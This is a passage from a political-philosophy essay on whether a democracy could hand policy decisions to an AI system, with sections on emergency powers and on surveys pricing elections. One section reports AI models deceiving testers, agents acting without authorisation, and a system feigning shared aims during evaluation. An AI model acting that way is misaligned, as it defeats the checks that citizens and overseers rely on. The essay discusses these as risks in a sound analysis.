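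Estlund says that the authority of democratic laws must have limits, but he does not try to locate them. In the case of 100,000 deaths a year, a person with a reasonable but mistaken doubt asks everyone else to accept an extra 1 in 500 risk of dying each year out of respect for her mistake. That seems too much to ask. Reasonable doubt would also be rarer here, because 100,000 deaths are 16 per cent of all deaths in the invented country. If the system governed some regions first and deaths there fell by a sixth, few people could reasonably deny that it worked. A gap of 5,000 deaths would be much easier to dispute.

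### Kinds of doubt, and the evidence for each

Stipulation removes several doubts. An AI system might get the facts wrong, apply values that citizens dispute, pursue aims nobody gave it, or serve whoever owns it, and citizens might be unable to tell.

The evidence on AI's reliability on facts is mixed. The political economist Andy Hall, in *Building Political Superintelligence*, recommends geopolitical forecasting as a hard test of political reasoning, and reports remarkable progress but a lot of room for improvement. He also reports that AI models in Japan advised left-wing voters to support the Japanese Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website but very little from established newspapers. A system Hall tried on shareholder votes came close to matching professional advisers, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily flipped its recommendation. When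 he asked a group of AI agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and they achieved almost nothing.

Forecasting accuracy is also an incomplete test of policy advice. If a system predicts 3,000 road deaths under the present speed limit, the country can check the prediction a year later. If it predicts that a lower limit would prevent 1,000 of those deaths, and voters reject the lower limit, nobody can observe what would have happened. Trying the lower limit in randomly chosen districts would help, but a country can't run such a trial on a treaty or a war. The outcome gap depends on the effects of policies that nobody adopted, so citizens will usually know less about it than about the system's forecasting record.

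Some of the most favourable evidence is about systems that help citizens decide for themselves. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team reported experiments in which several thousand people in Britain discussed political questions in small groups. Participants generally preferred statements of common ground drafted by an AI mediator to those drafted by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the ability to influence opinion is also a danger. In 2025 researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities reported that chatbots could shift British participants' political opinions, and that the techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* argues that such tools could remove the practical barriers that have kept referendums and citizens' initiatives under control.

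Evidence that AI systems can easily mislead voters would give people more reason to doubt AI advice, but also more reason to doubt what voters decide after hearing it. It would even undermine a vote to hand power to an AI system, since the system or its owners might have talked voters into it.

Disputed values are a separate problem that more accurate forecasts would not solve. Hall reports that AI models favour some views over others on contested issues, though Americans say they would prefer less slanted answers. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) criticises the 79-page constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Anthropic had earlier tested principles drafted with public participation and found the results different and in some respects better, but the constitution does not mention the experiment. The article grants that the document is serious work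 but objects that a company has no democratic authority to settle such principles. That objection would remain even if every principle in the document were right, so it is the same kind of objection as Estlund's complaint about standing.

The doubt that an AI system has hidden aims is the hardest to measure. Hall found that AI agents adopted the persona of aggrieved Marxists at higher rates after repetitive, grinding work, and he concludes that their preferences can drift while they act for someone. Developers have also reported models that deceived testers and agents that took unauthorised actions. These cases show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use, because some came from tests designed to provoke it and developers can report only the cases they find. Rost notes the further worry that a system might appear to share its developers' aims during evaluation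 and pursue others afterwards. Twenty years of excellent advice would give little reassurance, because such a system would have given excellent advice too.

A system can also serve its owners. Hall asks what would happen if a citizen told her AI agent to file a complaint against the company that runs it, since the company can change the agent's behaviour at any time. An early example of the hope that AI will instead serve the public came in September 2025, when Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a "minister" for public procurement and promised that it would keep corruption out of government contracts. But the people who set its criteria may still be open to bribery. Qureshi reports an argument that such dangers compound, because people who have lost economic power are less able to resist a power grab, and people who can no longer tell what is happening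 are less likely to notice one.

The remaining issue is that AI advice is hard to check. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that even correct decisions look arbitrary when a system can't give reasons people understand. Rost worries that the checks on a far more capable system would fail together. Auditors, courts and legislatures restrain a central bank fairly independently of one another, but their checks on such a system would all depend on the same limited human ability to understand it.

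Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a system has a hidden fault, and that each of three checks would miss the fault half the time. If the checks are independent, a faulty system passes all three one time in eight, and an approved system has about an 8 per cent chance of being faulty. If the checks always succeed or fail together, a faulty system passes all three half the time, and an approved system has a 25 per cent chance of being faulty.

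Some of these doubts will remain as AI improves. Better models should make fewer factual errors, but they may be harder to check because they know much more than the people they advise, which is also why their advice is worth having.

### How much doubt is enough

Doubt can justify rejecting a proposal even if the system will probably work as promised. Suppose that, over 30 years in the invented country, an AI system with a hidden failure would cause one million deaths and a system without one would prevent S deaths. If the chance of failure is p, the handover prevents more deaths than it causes, on average, when (1 − p) × S is greater than p × 1 million, or equivalently when p is below S ÷ (S + 1 million).

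The value of equal say lowers this limit, because citizens lose their say whether or not the system works. If E is the value, in lives, of their say over the 30 years, p must be below (S − E) ÷ (S + 1 million). If a year of equal say is worth nine hours of life per citizen, E is 50,000.

| Deaths averted each year if the system works | Lives saved over 30 years | Highest acceptable chance of failure if equal say has no value in itself | Highest acceptable chance if each say is worth nine hours a year |
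|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,500 | 0.15% | None |
| 5,000 | 150,000 | 13% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 3 million | 75% | 74% |

At a gap of 50 deaths, either doubt about the AI's advice or the value of an equal say is enough reason to reject the proposal. A pure instrumentalist should refuse if she thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance of hidden failure, and someone who values each say at nine hours should refuse even if there is no such chance. This may be why people find it hard to tell which reason persuades them.

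At 5,000 deaths, doubt about the AI's advice affects the decision more than the value of equal say does. Valuing equal say at nine hours a year changes the decision only for someone who puts the chance of failure between 9 and 13 per cent. Given the evidence about hidden aims and checking, few people could now be confident that the chance is below either figure. Equal say matters more if it is worth 20 hours a year, which lowers the highest acceptable chance of failure to about 3 per cent.

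At 100,000 deaths, both reasons fail. A country that thought failure as likely as success would still expect the handover to save a million lives on balance. Many people would hesitate to take that gamble, perhaps because they think it worse to cause deaths than to fail to prevent them. But even if lives lost through the handover count double, the limits on the chance of failure are still 60 per cent for this case and 7 per cent for the middle one. Doubt alone therefore gives a democrat no stopping point that holds as the gap grows, and neither does giving equal say a fixed weight.

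The figure of one million deaths is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. If a hidden failure would kill ten million people instead, the limits fall from 13 to 1.5 per cent in the middle case and from 75 to 23 per cent in the largest case.

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, show how far an instrumental case for democracy can go. They accept that one argument will weaken, since pooling many voters' judgments adds less accuracy when individual predictions are already very good. But they think the argument from correcting errors grows stronger. Voters can remove bad rulers without knowing the best policy, as long as they can see that things are going badly. This matters more when the future is less certain and bad rulers could entrench themselves for longer. Goldstein and Salib also warn, in discussing central planning, that public policy cannot rest on the assumption of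 a perfect AI overlord. These arguments give someone who sees no intrinsic value in equal say a good reason to keep elections, at least until the gap in outcomes is very large or doubts about AI have shrunk.

### Failures without limit and failures nobody can undo

Doubt about AI can justify keeping democracy however large the gap in outcomes only if the possible harm is unlimited. If failure would kill all 50 million citizens, the highest acceptable chance of failure is about 0.3 per cent in the middle case and 6 per cent in the largest. If failure were infinitely bad, no chance above zero would be acceptable, however many lives the system would save. That position is fanatical in the same way as giving political equality absolute priority. It would also be inconsistent to apply it only to AI, because elected governments control nuclear weapons and so carry some risk of catastrophe too.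 The handover should be judged by how much it would change that risk, which an AI system might even reduce by making war less likely.

Permanence matters because it would prevent the country from reversing a failure. Duration alone does not change the 13 per cent limit, because a failure would cost about 33,000 lives a year for ever instead of for 30 years, but a system that worked would also save 5,000 lives a year for ever, so the ratio stays the same. If the country could notice a failure after three years and restore democracy, it would lose 100,000 lives instead of a million, and it could accept the system at any chance of failure below 60 per cent. If noticing took ten years, the limit would be 31 per cent. The benefit of being able to reverse a failure is separate from the value of waiting to learn more about whether equal say matters, since it would hold even for someone sure that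 equal say does not matter.

To take power back from an AI system, a country needs people who can still govern as well as the legal right to do it. A contributor to the discussion of *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that people would have to stay competent at making decisions during the period when that seemed least necessary. Airlines face a small version of this problem with pilots who rarely fly by hand. A country could keep some policy areas under ordinary government for practice, or have officials prepare their own recommendations before they see the system's, though both would give up some of the system's benefit.

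Competence can also fade without any formal transfer of power. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* describes AI spreading through government piece by piece, largely without citizens' notice or consent. One commenter on *Types of handoff to AIs* remarks that when a president makes every decision himself but relies on an AI system's briefings, the arrangement begins to look like "decision handoff in disguise". Citizens of such a country could still vote, but if neither they nor their representatives could judge the briefings, they would face much the same risk of hidden failure as under an AI ruler. They might also be slower to notice it, because nobody had announced a change.

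Whatever makes a failure reversible also preserves much of citizens' say. A country that can vote to dismiss an AI system after three years has a great deal of control over it, as it does over a government between elections. Someone who cares only about results should insist on that power because it makes a much higher chance of failure acceptable, and someone who values equal say should insist on it for its own sake. They would disagree about giving it up only if the system performed better when nobody could dismiss it, for instance because it could then carry out plans that take longer than one term to produce results.

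## Emergency powers as a limited exception to democratic rule

Democracies already have a way to temporarily reduce their citizens' say. In a state of emergency, a government may rule by decree, suspend some rights and bypass parliament until the danger passes. About nine in ten constitutions allow this, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2024), and at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014. Someone who values an equal say, but thinks much worse outcomes can outweigh it, might hope to handle such cases with a similar temporary exception.

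### From Roman dictators to rising majorities

In the Roman Republic, two elected consuls normally shared power, and each could block the other. When a war or revolt seemed to need a single commander, the Senate asked a consul to name a dictator, usually someone other than himself. The dictator held office for at most six months, and custom required him to resign sooner if he finished his task. Livy says that Cincinnatus rescued a trapped army and resigned after about two weeks. The other magistrates stayed in office, and Machiavelli thought the arrangement was safe because a dictator could not take authority away from the Senate or the people. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, says that the Senate regularly assessed and renewed dictators' powers, but the usual account is that the office simply expired.

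The Romans stopped appointing dictators of this kind after 202 BC. Sulla revived the title in 82 BC with no time limit and used it to rewrite the constitution, and Caesar took it for life in 44 BC. Both had armies loyal to them personally, so the Senate could not enforce the old limits.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, distinguished two kinds of dictatorship in 1921. A commissarial dictator, such as Cincinnatus, is commissioned by an existing authority and suspends the constitution in order to protect it. A sovereign dictator sets aside the existing order to make way for a new one and claims to act for the people. A year later, Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, and argued that no law can list every emergency in advance. This weakens his distinction, because a commissarial dictator who may also decide when the emergency is over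 can become a sovereign one by never declaring it over.

Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, proposed eleven conditions to prevent that in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). The main ones are that emergency rule must be necessary to preserve the state and its constitutional order, and that the people who will hold the powers may not decide when it begins or ends. The government must also provide for its end at the start. Officials may not depart from normal procedure more than the crisis requires or make permanent changes, and they remain answerable for what they do. Afterwards, the country must return as fully as possible to its previous condition.

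Rossiter thought democracy was worth any sacrifice, including its own temporary suspension. On this view, citizens give up some democracy now to have more later, so even someone who gives absolute priority to citizens having an equal say could accept it. Suspending elections to save lives when the state is in no danger is different, because citizens give up democracy for something else. Rossiter's conditions may still be a good guide to limiting emergency powers in that case, but his argument doesn't justify using them.

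After the attacks of September 2001, the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator". The executive could act alone for a week or two, and a simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months. Further two-month extensions would need 60 per cent of the vote, then 70, then 80 for each one after that. A government with a comfortable majority could therefore start an emergency but would soon need opposition votes to continue it. In a legislature of 500, 101 members could eventually block an extension.

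Few constitutions come close to these designs. Bjørnskov and Voigt report that in 2017, 81 per cent of emergency provisions let the head of state declare an emergency, up from 59 per cent in 1950, though in some countries the head of state only acts on the cabinet's advice. In 56 per cent, another body had to approve the declaration. Only 36 per cent set a time limit and required the legislature to approve an extension, and 15 per cent forbade dissolving the legislature. On an index of emergency powers running from 0 (the tightest limits) to 1 (no limits), democracies and autocracies both average 0.31. The index covers only constitutional texts, so it does not cover ordinary laws or whether governments obey the rules.

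### Article 48

The best-known failure is Germany's Weimar Republic. Article 48 of its 1919 constitution let the president take any measures necessary to restore public safety and order, including suspending basic rights. He had to report these measures to the Reichstag, the parliament, which could cancel them by majority vote. The article set no time limit, and another article let the president dissolve the Reichstag.

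The first president, Friedrich Ebert, used Article 48 more than a hundred times, often against uprisings, and his use of it during the crisis of 1923 may have saved the republic. In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget, and President Paul von Hindenburg enacted it by decree. When the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930 but only five in 1932, when the president issued about 60 emergency decrees.

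In February 1933, after Adolf Hitler became chancellor, a decree under Article 48 suspended civil liberties "until further notice", and it remained in force until 1945. The Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without the Reichstag, was due to expire in 1937, but by then the Reichstag contained only Nazis and their guests, and it renewed the act.

Article 48 was only part of the cause. Germany was in a severe depression, and no coalition of democratic parties had a majority after 1930, so a stricter article might have left the country without a functioning government. But the article gave the parties less reason to compromise, because government could continue without them. The president could also dismiss the body responsible for a separate check, which made that check almost useless.

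### Whether emergencies damage democracies

In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. They used the V-Dem Institute's ratings of political institutions by more than 3,000 experts, which show 54 cases of substantial decline or collapse. In a 2019 Good Authority article, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, they add that 86 per cent of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. However, many declines without an emergency may have ended the same way.

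Selection is a serious problem here, because an insurgency may both prompt an emergency and damage democracy by itself, and a leader who already means to entrench himself may declare an emergency as part of his plan. Lührmann and Rooney adjust for factors such as economic development and inequality, but these reveal little about a leader's intentions. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), compares emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a serious illness and also make it worse. That version put the increase in risk at 59 per cent, so the estimate depends somewhat on the details of the analysis.

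Turkey shows how hard it is to separate the two. After soldiers attempted a coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared a state of emergency, and his government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. The coup attempt was real, and Erdoğan had been weakening his opponents for years. But he could hardly have dismissed so many people so quickly without emergency decrees. Parliament extended the emergency seven times, by three months each time, and while it was in force, Turks voted to give the president more power.

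Even a modest effect would matter when deciding whether emergency powers are justified. If all 60 countries had been democracies throughout those 43 years, 54 declines would mean a risk of about 2 per cent a year, and an increase of 75 per cent would make it 3.5 per cent. If a year's say is again worth nine hours of life to each citizen, the invented country may suspend it for a year if doing so saves more than 1,667 lives. Suppose that erosion would deprive citizens of 30 years of equal say, which is worth 50,000 lives by the same measure. The extra 1.5 percentage points of risk are then equivalent to losing 750 more lives, so emergency powers would have to save about 2,400. If selection explains half of the association, the figure is about 2,040.

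Most emergencies don't end like Turkey's. *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) examines how quickly countries regained their earlier institutional quality and civil liberties after 850 emergencies. A fair share recovered very quickly, but some may never have fully recovered. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, though here too such countries may have had weaker institutions to begin with.

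Governments often break the rules on emergencies as well. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) classifies 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, about one in seven. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its powers during it or prolonged it beyond the legal limit. Autocracies broke the law more often than democracies. Unlawful emergencies were also more common where a second chamber had to approve the declaration. This may be because a government that needs more approvals has more rules to break, rather than because second chambers do harm.

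The evidence that emergency powers save lives, as they are supposed to, is weak. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, find that the more advantages a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die in a natural disaster of a given severity. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. Another possible explanation is that countries with poor hospitals and weak administrations also tend to have powerful executives. They also find that countries were more likely to suffer further terrorist attacks under a state of emergency, but governments presumably declare emergencies when they expect more attacks. These results undermine the assumption that giving up some democratic say in a crisis reliably saves lives, though they don't show that emergency powers cause deaths.

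### The pandemic decrees

The Covid pandemic made it easier to compare how governments use emergency powers, because almost all of them faced the same threat at about the same time. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, half the world's total, had declared a state of emergency over it, and at least 125 did so during the pandemic. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) concludes that political incentives largely explain which governments declared emergencies in the first wave, and that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media.

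Some governments disabled the bodies that were supposed to check them. Serbia's constitution required parliament to confirm the emergency. But four days before declaring it, the government had banned gatherings of more than 100 people, and it argued that the ban prevented parliament from meeting. Other governments avoided the emergency rules. India's government imposed a nationwide lockdown by executive decree without involving parliament, and Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt think governments treat decrees as a substitute for declaring an emergency. If so, stricter conditions for declaring one may push governments towards powers with fewer conditions. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a similar pattern in India outside the pandemic, with numerous presidential orders amounting to undeclared rule by decree.

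In Hungary, emergency measures outlasted the emergency. On 30 March 2020 parliament gave Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government power to rule by decree indefinitely, and made spreading false information that might obstruct emergency measures a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The government ended the emergency in June, but *COVID-19 and shrinking civic spaces* reports that the ban on "scaremongering" stayed in the criminal code, and that new laws let the government restrict movement and assembly in a future health crisis without parliament's approval. Hungary's 2011 constitution, which Orbán's party wrote, scores 0.71 on the index of emergency powers. In the March vote, 137 of the 199 members supported the government, enough for Ackerman's 60 per cent step but not for 70 per cent. His rising majority requirement might therefore have given the opposition a veto, but a party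 that can write the constitution is unlikely to include such a requirement.

V-Dem's brief *Pandemic Backsliding* put 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline during the pandemic, and La Placa's *Pandemic and Constitutional Degradation, a 'Long Covid' Effect* (2025) compares constitutional damage to a lingering illness. Governments in most established democracies, however, lifted their restrictions and held elections again. *The Bound Executive* (2021) uses the pandemic to examine the common claim, often associated with Schmitt, that ordinary checks disappear in a crisis, and its title indicates that they do not.

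Spain's Constitutional Court ruled in July 2021 that the government had used the wrong kind of emergency to impose its first lockdown, and in October that a later six-month extension was also unlawful. Both emergencies had ended before the court ruled on them. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) finds that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and that a stronger rule of law went with a higher risk. Cases like Spain's may help explain this. Democracies may have stricter rules to break, and their courts are freer to rule against the government. The finding therefore does not show that autocrats respected their citizens' rights more.

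### A climate emergency

Mittiga extends the case for emergency powers from wars and epidemics to climate change. He distinguishes two levels of legitimacy. Foundational legitimacy requires a government to keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. Contingent legitimacy requires it to use power in ways its citizens can accept. The standards for this vary with time and place, and in today's democracies they include elections and individual rights. The two levels normally go together, but Mittiga argues that safety has priority when they conflict, because democracy cannot exist in a society that has collapsed.

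1. No government is legitimate unless it protects its citizens' essential safety.
2. Democratic procedures and individual rights matter for legitimacy too, but they cannot last without safety.
3. So where they stand in the way of protecting citizens from a grave threat, a government may relax or suspend them as far as necessary.
4. Climate change is, or may soon be, such a threat, and democratic procedures or rights may stand in the way of dealing with it.
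5. So legitimacy may require authoritarian measures against climate change.

The measures he considers include restricting meat eating, censoring climate denial, barring candidates with strong ties to polluting industries, and allowing an institution to overturn referendums that reject carbon taxes. He says emergency measures should be necessary, have a reasonable chance of working, and go no further than the crisis requires. He intends the argument as a warning that countries should act before such measures become necessary, not as an endorsement of authoritarian rule.

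The argument is strongest for threats to a country's survival. It does not follow that safety always comes first, because a society can lose many people without collapsing. Even with 100,000 avoidable deaths a year, the invented country could keep holding elections indefinitely. If every avoidable death counted as a failure of foundational legitimacy, safety would have absolute priority over equal say and no government would be legitimate. If only collapse counts, the argument does not apply to any of the three gaps.

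The fourth step is also doubtful. Mittiga leaves open whether authoritarian governments do better on climate, calling it an empirical question, but whether his necessity condition is met depends largely on the answer. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) agrees with Lazar and Wallace that climate disasters weaken democratic legitimacy but "authoritarianism is not the answer", and adds that fossil-fuel interests can capture policy under either kind of regime. ZNetwork's *Eco Authoritarianism or Real Upgraded Democracy* replies to Mittiga that Western states are not really democratic, and that this explains their failure to enact meaningful climate policies. This reply is somewhat convincing where companies have blocked popular measures, but less so where voters rejected carbon taxes, as in Washington State.

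Deadlines make emergency powers seem more clearly necessary than they are. Mittiga says global emissions must fall by 80 per cent by 2030 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C of warming, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in its 2018 report that carbon dioxide emissions had to fall by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels. A government that could use such an estimate to justify suspending elections would have a reason to choose the more alarming one.

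Mittiga also allows ordinary standards to return only when the credible threat has passed, which could take many decades for climate change. He notes critically that the "emergency" over terrorism has lasted in the United States since 2001. He suggests that the climate crisis may permanently change what people count as legitimate, perhaps by requiring governments to follow expert evidence and giving experts a veto over legislation. Some of these changes may be good, but a government that uses emergency powers to introduce a new standard of legitimacy is no longer a commissarial dictatorship in Schmitt's sense.

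### When there is no date to return to

An AI system that would prevent 5,000 deaths a year through better policy creates the same difficulty. Voters might learn to choose as well as the system, but nobody could say when. A country could still limit a transfer of power, but it could not meet Rossiter's conditions that emergency measures be temporary and that normal government return when the crisis ends.

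The separation between declaring an emergency and using the powers carries over, since whoever would run the system should not also measure the gap in outcomes. Serbia and Weimar show that the body measuring the gap must also be able to meet and be safe from dismissal. Its task would be harder than a legislature's in a flood, because the gap, unlike a flood, cannot be observed directly.

Expiry dates could also limit an AI system's powers, but their effects would differ. Letting emergency powers lapse does little harm once a crisis fades, whereas letting a working AI system's powers lapse would mean 5,000 more deaths a year. Ackerman's rising majority suits a crisis because the need for special powers should shrink with time. Applied to an AI system, it would let 101 members of a legislature of 500 end an arrangement that had saved thousands of people, just when the evidence for it was becoming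 strong. But lowering the required majority as evidence accumulates would also be a mistake, because the danger that officials will forget how to govern grows with time. A constant requirement, such as a 60 per cent vote every three years, seems the best compromise, though it would protect citizens only if the members could judge the system's record for themselves.

Review has to change more. Courts have a poor record of restraining governments during emergencies and often rule only after the emergency is over, as in Spain. A lasting transfer doesn't end, so auditors and courts would have to examine the system while it was in charge. They would have more time, though, because a transfer justified by a lasting advantage is not urgent. The legislature could debate it for a year and try it in a few districts first. The government would also have no excuse to ban protests, restrict the press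 or postpone elections, the emergency measures that most help rulers stay in power. A transfer of road safety policy could therefore come with stricter safeguards than any emergency powers do.

For the same reason, a government should not use emergency powers to make the transfer, even though they are already in the constitution and may be the quickest route. A steady loss of 5,000 lives a year is a reason to change the ordinary rules by the ordinary procedure. Emergency powers are also a weaker moral precedent for the transfer than they seem. On Viehoff's view, a short interruption of equal control may be a very small loss to citizens, so someone can accept a lockdown by decree without agreeing to give up her say permanently.

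A country could create return dates artificially, for example by letting the AI system decide road safety policy for five years out of six and returning the decisions to elected politicians in the sixth. Officials would stay in practice, citizens would regularly regain their say, and comparing the years would give some evidence of how large the gap in deaths was. If the gap were 5,000 deaths a year, this arrangement would lead to 25,000 more deaths over 30 years than leaving the decisions to the AI system throughout, compared with 150,000 more if politicians always made them. The arrangement's extra deaths average about 833 a year, or a little over four hours of life per citizen, and anyone who supports it has to think that regaining control is worth at least that loss.

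## What people say they would trade for democracy, in experiments and surveys

In ordinary polls, people can praise democracy without giving anything up for it. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, note that over 90 per cent of respondents prefer democracy to its alternatives in almost every country that the large international polls cover. Their own experiment instead makes people choose between democracy and other things they want.

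### How an experiment can price elections

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between invented options whose features vary at random. Adserà and colleagues showed seven pairs of imaginary societies to about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. An American might compare a society with free elections, no public health insurance and a personal income of $4,800 a month with one that had no elections, public insurance and a personal income of $7,500. The societies also differed in average income, in inequality, and in whether effort or personal connections helped people get ahead. Respondents chose one society from each pair and rated both.

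Because the features vary at random, societies with and without elections are otherwise the same on average. If respondents prefer the ones with elections, the elections must be the reason. Dividing the effect of elections by the effect of extra income gives the value of elections in terms of income. For example, if elections raise a society's rating by one point and an extra month's average income raises it by half a point, elections are worth two months' average income.

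Elections raised the chance that respondents would choose a society by about 40 percentage points in Brazil and France and by more than 50 in the United States. Adserà and colleagues calculated from the ratings that people would need extra income worth 168 per cent of the national average to give up elections in Brazil, 219 per cent in the United States and 236 per cent in France, which would roughly triple an average earner's income.

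They also estimated that about three-quarters of people would choose the society with elections if the two were otherwise identical, and that most of the rest opposed elections only weakly. In Brazil and France, a majority would choose the society without elections only if incomes in it were about 400 per cent higher. In the United States, incomes would have to be about 500 per cent higher. The French were more willing to give up elections for public health insurance than for money. When only the society without elections offered the insurance, French support for the one with elections fell to just over half.

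The weakness of these estimates is that respondents saw personal incomes of only 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so nobody was offered a tripled income. The researchers extrapolated far beyond that range by assuming that each extra dollar counts as much as the last.

### Eight countries, eight prices

Their next experiment used a much wider range of incomes, up to about 2.8 times the national average, and added a new feature, how often people are afraid to walk alone at night. *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix 2026), a discussion paper, reports the results. In spring 2025, about 2,000 people in each of six countries, plus 1,200 in Argentina and 800 in Singapore, compared eight pairs of societies.

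| Country | Rise in the chance of choosing a society if it has free elections | Median price of elections, as a share of average monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 49 points | 170% |
| United States | about 25 points | 119% |
| Mexico | about 25 points | 90% |
| South Africa | about 25 points | 80% |
| Philippines | 19 points | 67% |
| India (urban) | 10 points | 46% |
| Singapore | 15 points | 41% |
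| China (urban) | 9 points | 27% |

People in different countries placed fairly similar value on income and safety, but differed more on elections. Where respondents lived accounted for over half of the explained variation in how much they valued elections, compared with under a third for income and safety. Within countries, people who thought their compatriots were not ready for democracy valued elections less.

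These prices depend heavily on the design of the experiment. When calculated from ratings in both experiments, the American price fell from 219 per cent of average income to about 100 per cent. Americans may have changed their minds in the three years between the experiments, but the survey company, the range of incomes and the list of features had changed too. Elsewhere in the same paper, the researchers put the American price at two or three times average income, so the figure in the table is quite uncertain.

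The low price in China may be unreliable, because respondents there may hesitate to tell a survey that they want free elections, and people who have never voted in one may not know what they would be giving up. But prices were also low in Singapore and India, which hold elections.

Elections mattered about as much to people offered high incomes as to people offered low ones. But people offered high incomes needed two to four times as much extra money to make up for losing elections, because an extra dollar means less to someone who already has plenty. Above about twice the average income, more money hardly improved a society's rating. So if an AI government made everybody rich, offering more money would be a poor way to persuade people to give up the vote, and saving lives might work better.

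### Elections compared with courts and a free press

In mid-2024 other researchers ran a similar experiment in Britain, Hungary, Israel, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden, with 1,500 to 2,300 people in each country. They varied income and six features of democracy: free and fair elections, uncensored media, the opposition's freedom to demonstrate, government obedience to the courts, parliamentary oversight, and whether the government bends the law to deal with pressing problems.

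In every country, people valued elections more than any other single feature. They valued them at 60 per cent of average income in Portugal, 71 in Britain, 72 in Hungary, 90 in Israel, 101 in Spain and 197 in Sweden. A majority in each of Britain, Hungary, Israel, Poland and Portugal would have given up elections if their personal income doubled. People would have given up the other features for much less. Israelis would have given up parliamentary oversight for a 13 per cent rise in income, and in most of the countries a majority would have accepted censorship of critical media for a rise of about 50 per cent.

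But people would have needed more money to give up all five other features at once than to give up elections. A government could therefore pay people to give up the features one at a time, even if they would refuse to give them all up together. Transfers of power to an AI system might work in the same way. Citizens might accept losing their say over road safety, then vaccination, then planning, and end up with an arrangement they would have rejected at the start.

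The researchers warn that the prices depend on which features they included and are less reliable than the comparisons between features. The same caution applies to the experiments by Adserà and colleagues.

### Trading democracy for a party's victory

People seem less attached to democracy when they choose between politicians. In an experiment Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik published in 2020, Americans chose between candidates with different parties and policies. Some candidates took undemocratic positions, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party or ignoring court rulings. Most voters stayed with a candidate whose party and policies they liked, even when that candidate took such a position. Graham and Svolik estimated that only about 3.5 per cent of voters would realistically punish such behaviour.

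Adserà and colleagues think this result is compatible with theirs because the violations differ so much in size. A voter may accept fewer polling stations but refuse to live without elections. This is plausible, and the low prices people put on courts and a free press support it. But the two kinds of experiment also offer different rewards, a larger salary in one and the policies of the voter's own party in the other. Someone who prefers her own party's policies may believe they are better for everybody, and so be trading democracy for what she sees as better government. That trade is closer to the choice an AI system would present than trading democracy for a larger salary is.

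### Trading liberty for lives

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Marcella Alsan and colleagues surveyed several hundred thousand people in 15 countries. Many were willing to give up some civil liberties for better public health. People who faced greater health risks were more willing to do so, and poorer people were less willing. New information changed people's answers, and their willingness fell as the pandemic continued, then levelled off.

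This is useful evidence that people are willing to trade some of their liberties. But these were mostly liberties such as freedom of movement and privacy, and most people expected to get them back. Someone's willingness to accept a three-month curfew does not show how many lives would have to be saved for her to give up voting permanently.

No experiment seems to have asked people to choose between elections and a government that would avert a stated number of deaths. The answers might be hard to interpret anyway, because people respond weakly to differences between large numbers. In a well-known American study from the early 1990s, people said they would pay about $80 to save birds from dying in oil ponds, whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Respondents who would keep elections even if that meant 5,000 more deaths a year might say the same at 100,000, because both numbers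 sound large.

Researchers could reduce this problem by telling some respondents the number of deaths (5,000 in the invented country) and others their own yearly risk (1 in 10,000). If the two groups answered very differently, neither answer would reliably show what people value.

### Government by experts

People who tell pollsters they support government by experts may not want to replace democracy with it. In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked people in 38 countries whether various systems of government would be good. In the median country, 49 per cent said it would be good for experts, instead of elected officials, to make decisions, but 78 per cent said representative democracy was good. People judged each system separately, so many could approve of both.

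Eri Bertsou and Daniele Caramani found that a substantial group of people in nine European democracies admired expertise and distrusted politicians. A person can hold both attitudes without wanting to give up the vote. She may say that experts should decide because she wants politicians to listen to doctors during an epidemic, or because she thinks her government is incompetent.

### The most quoted poll on AI government

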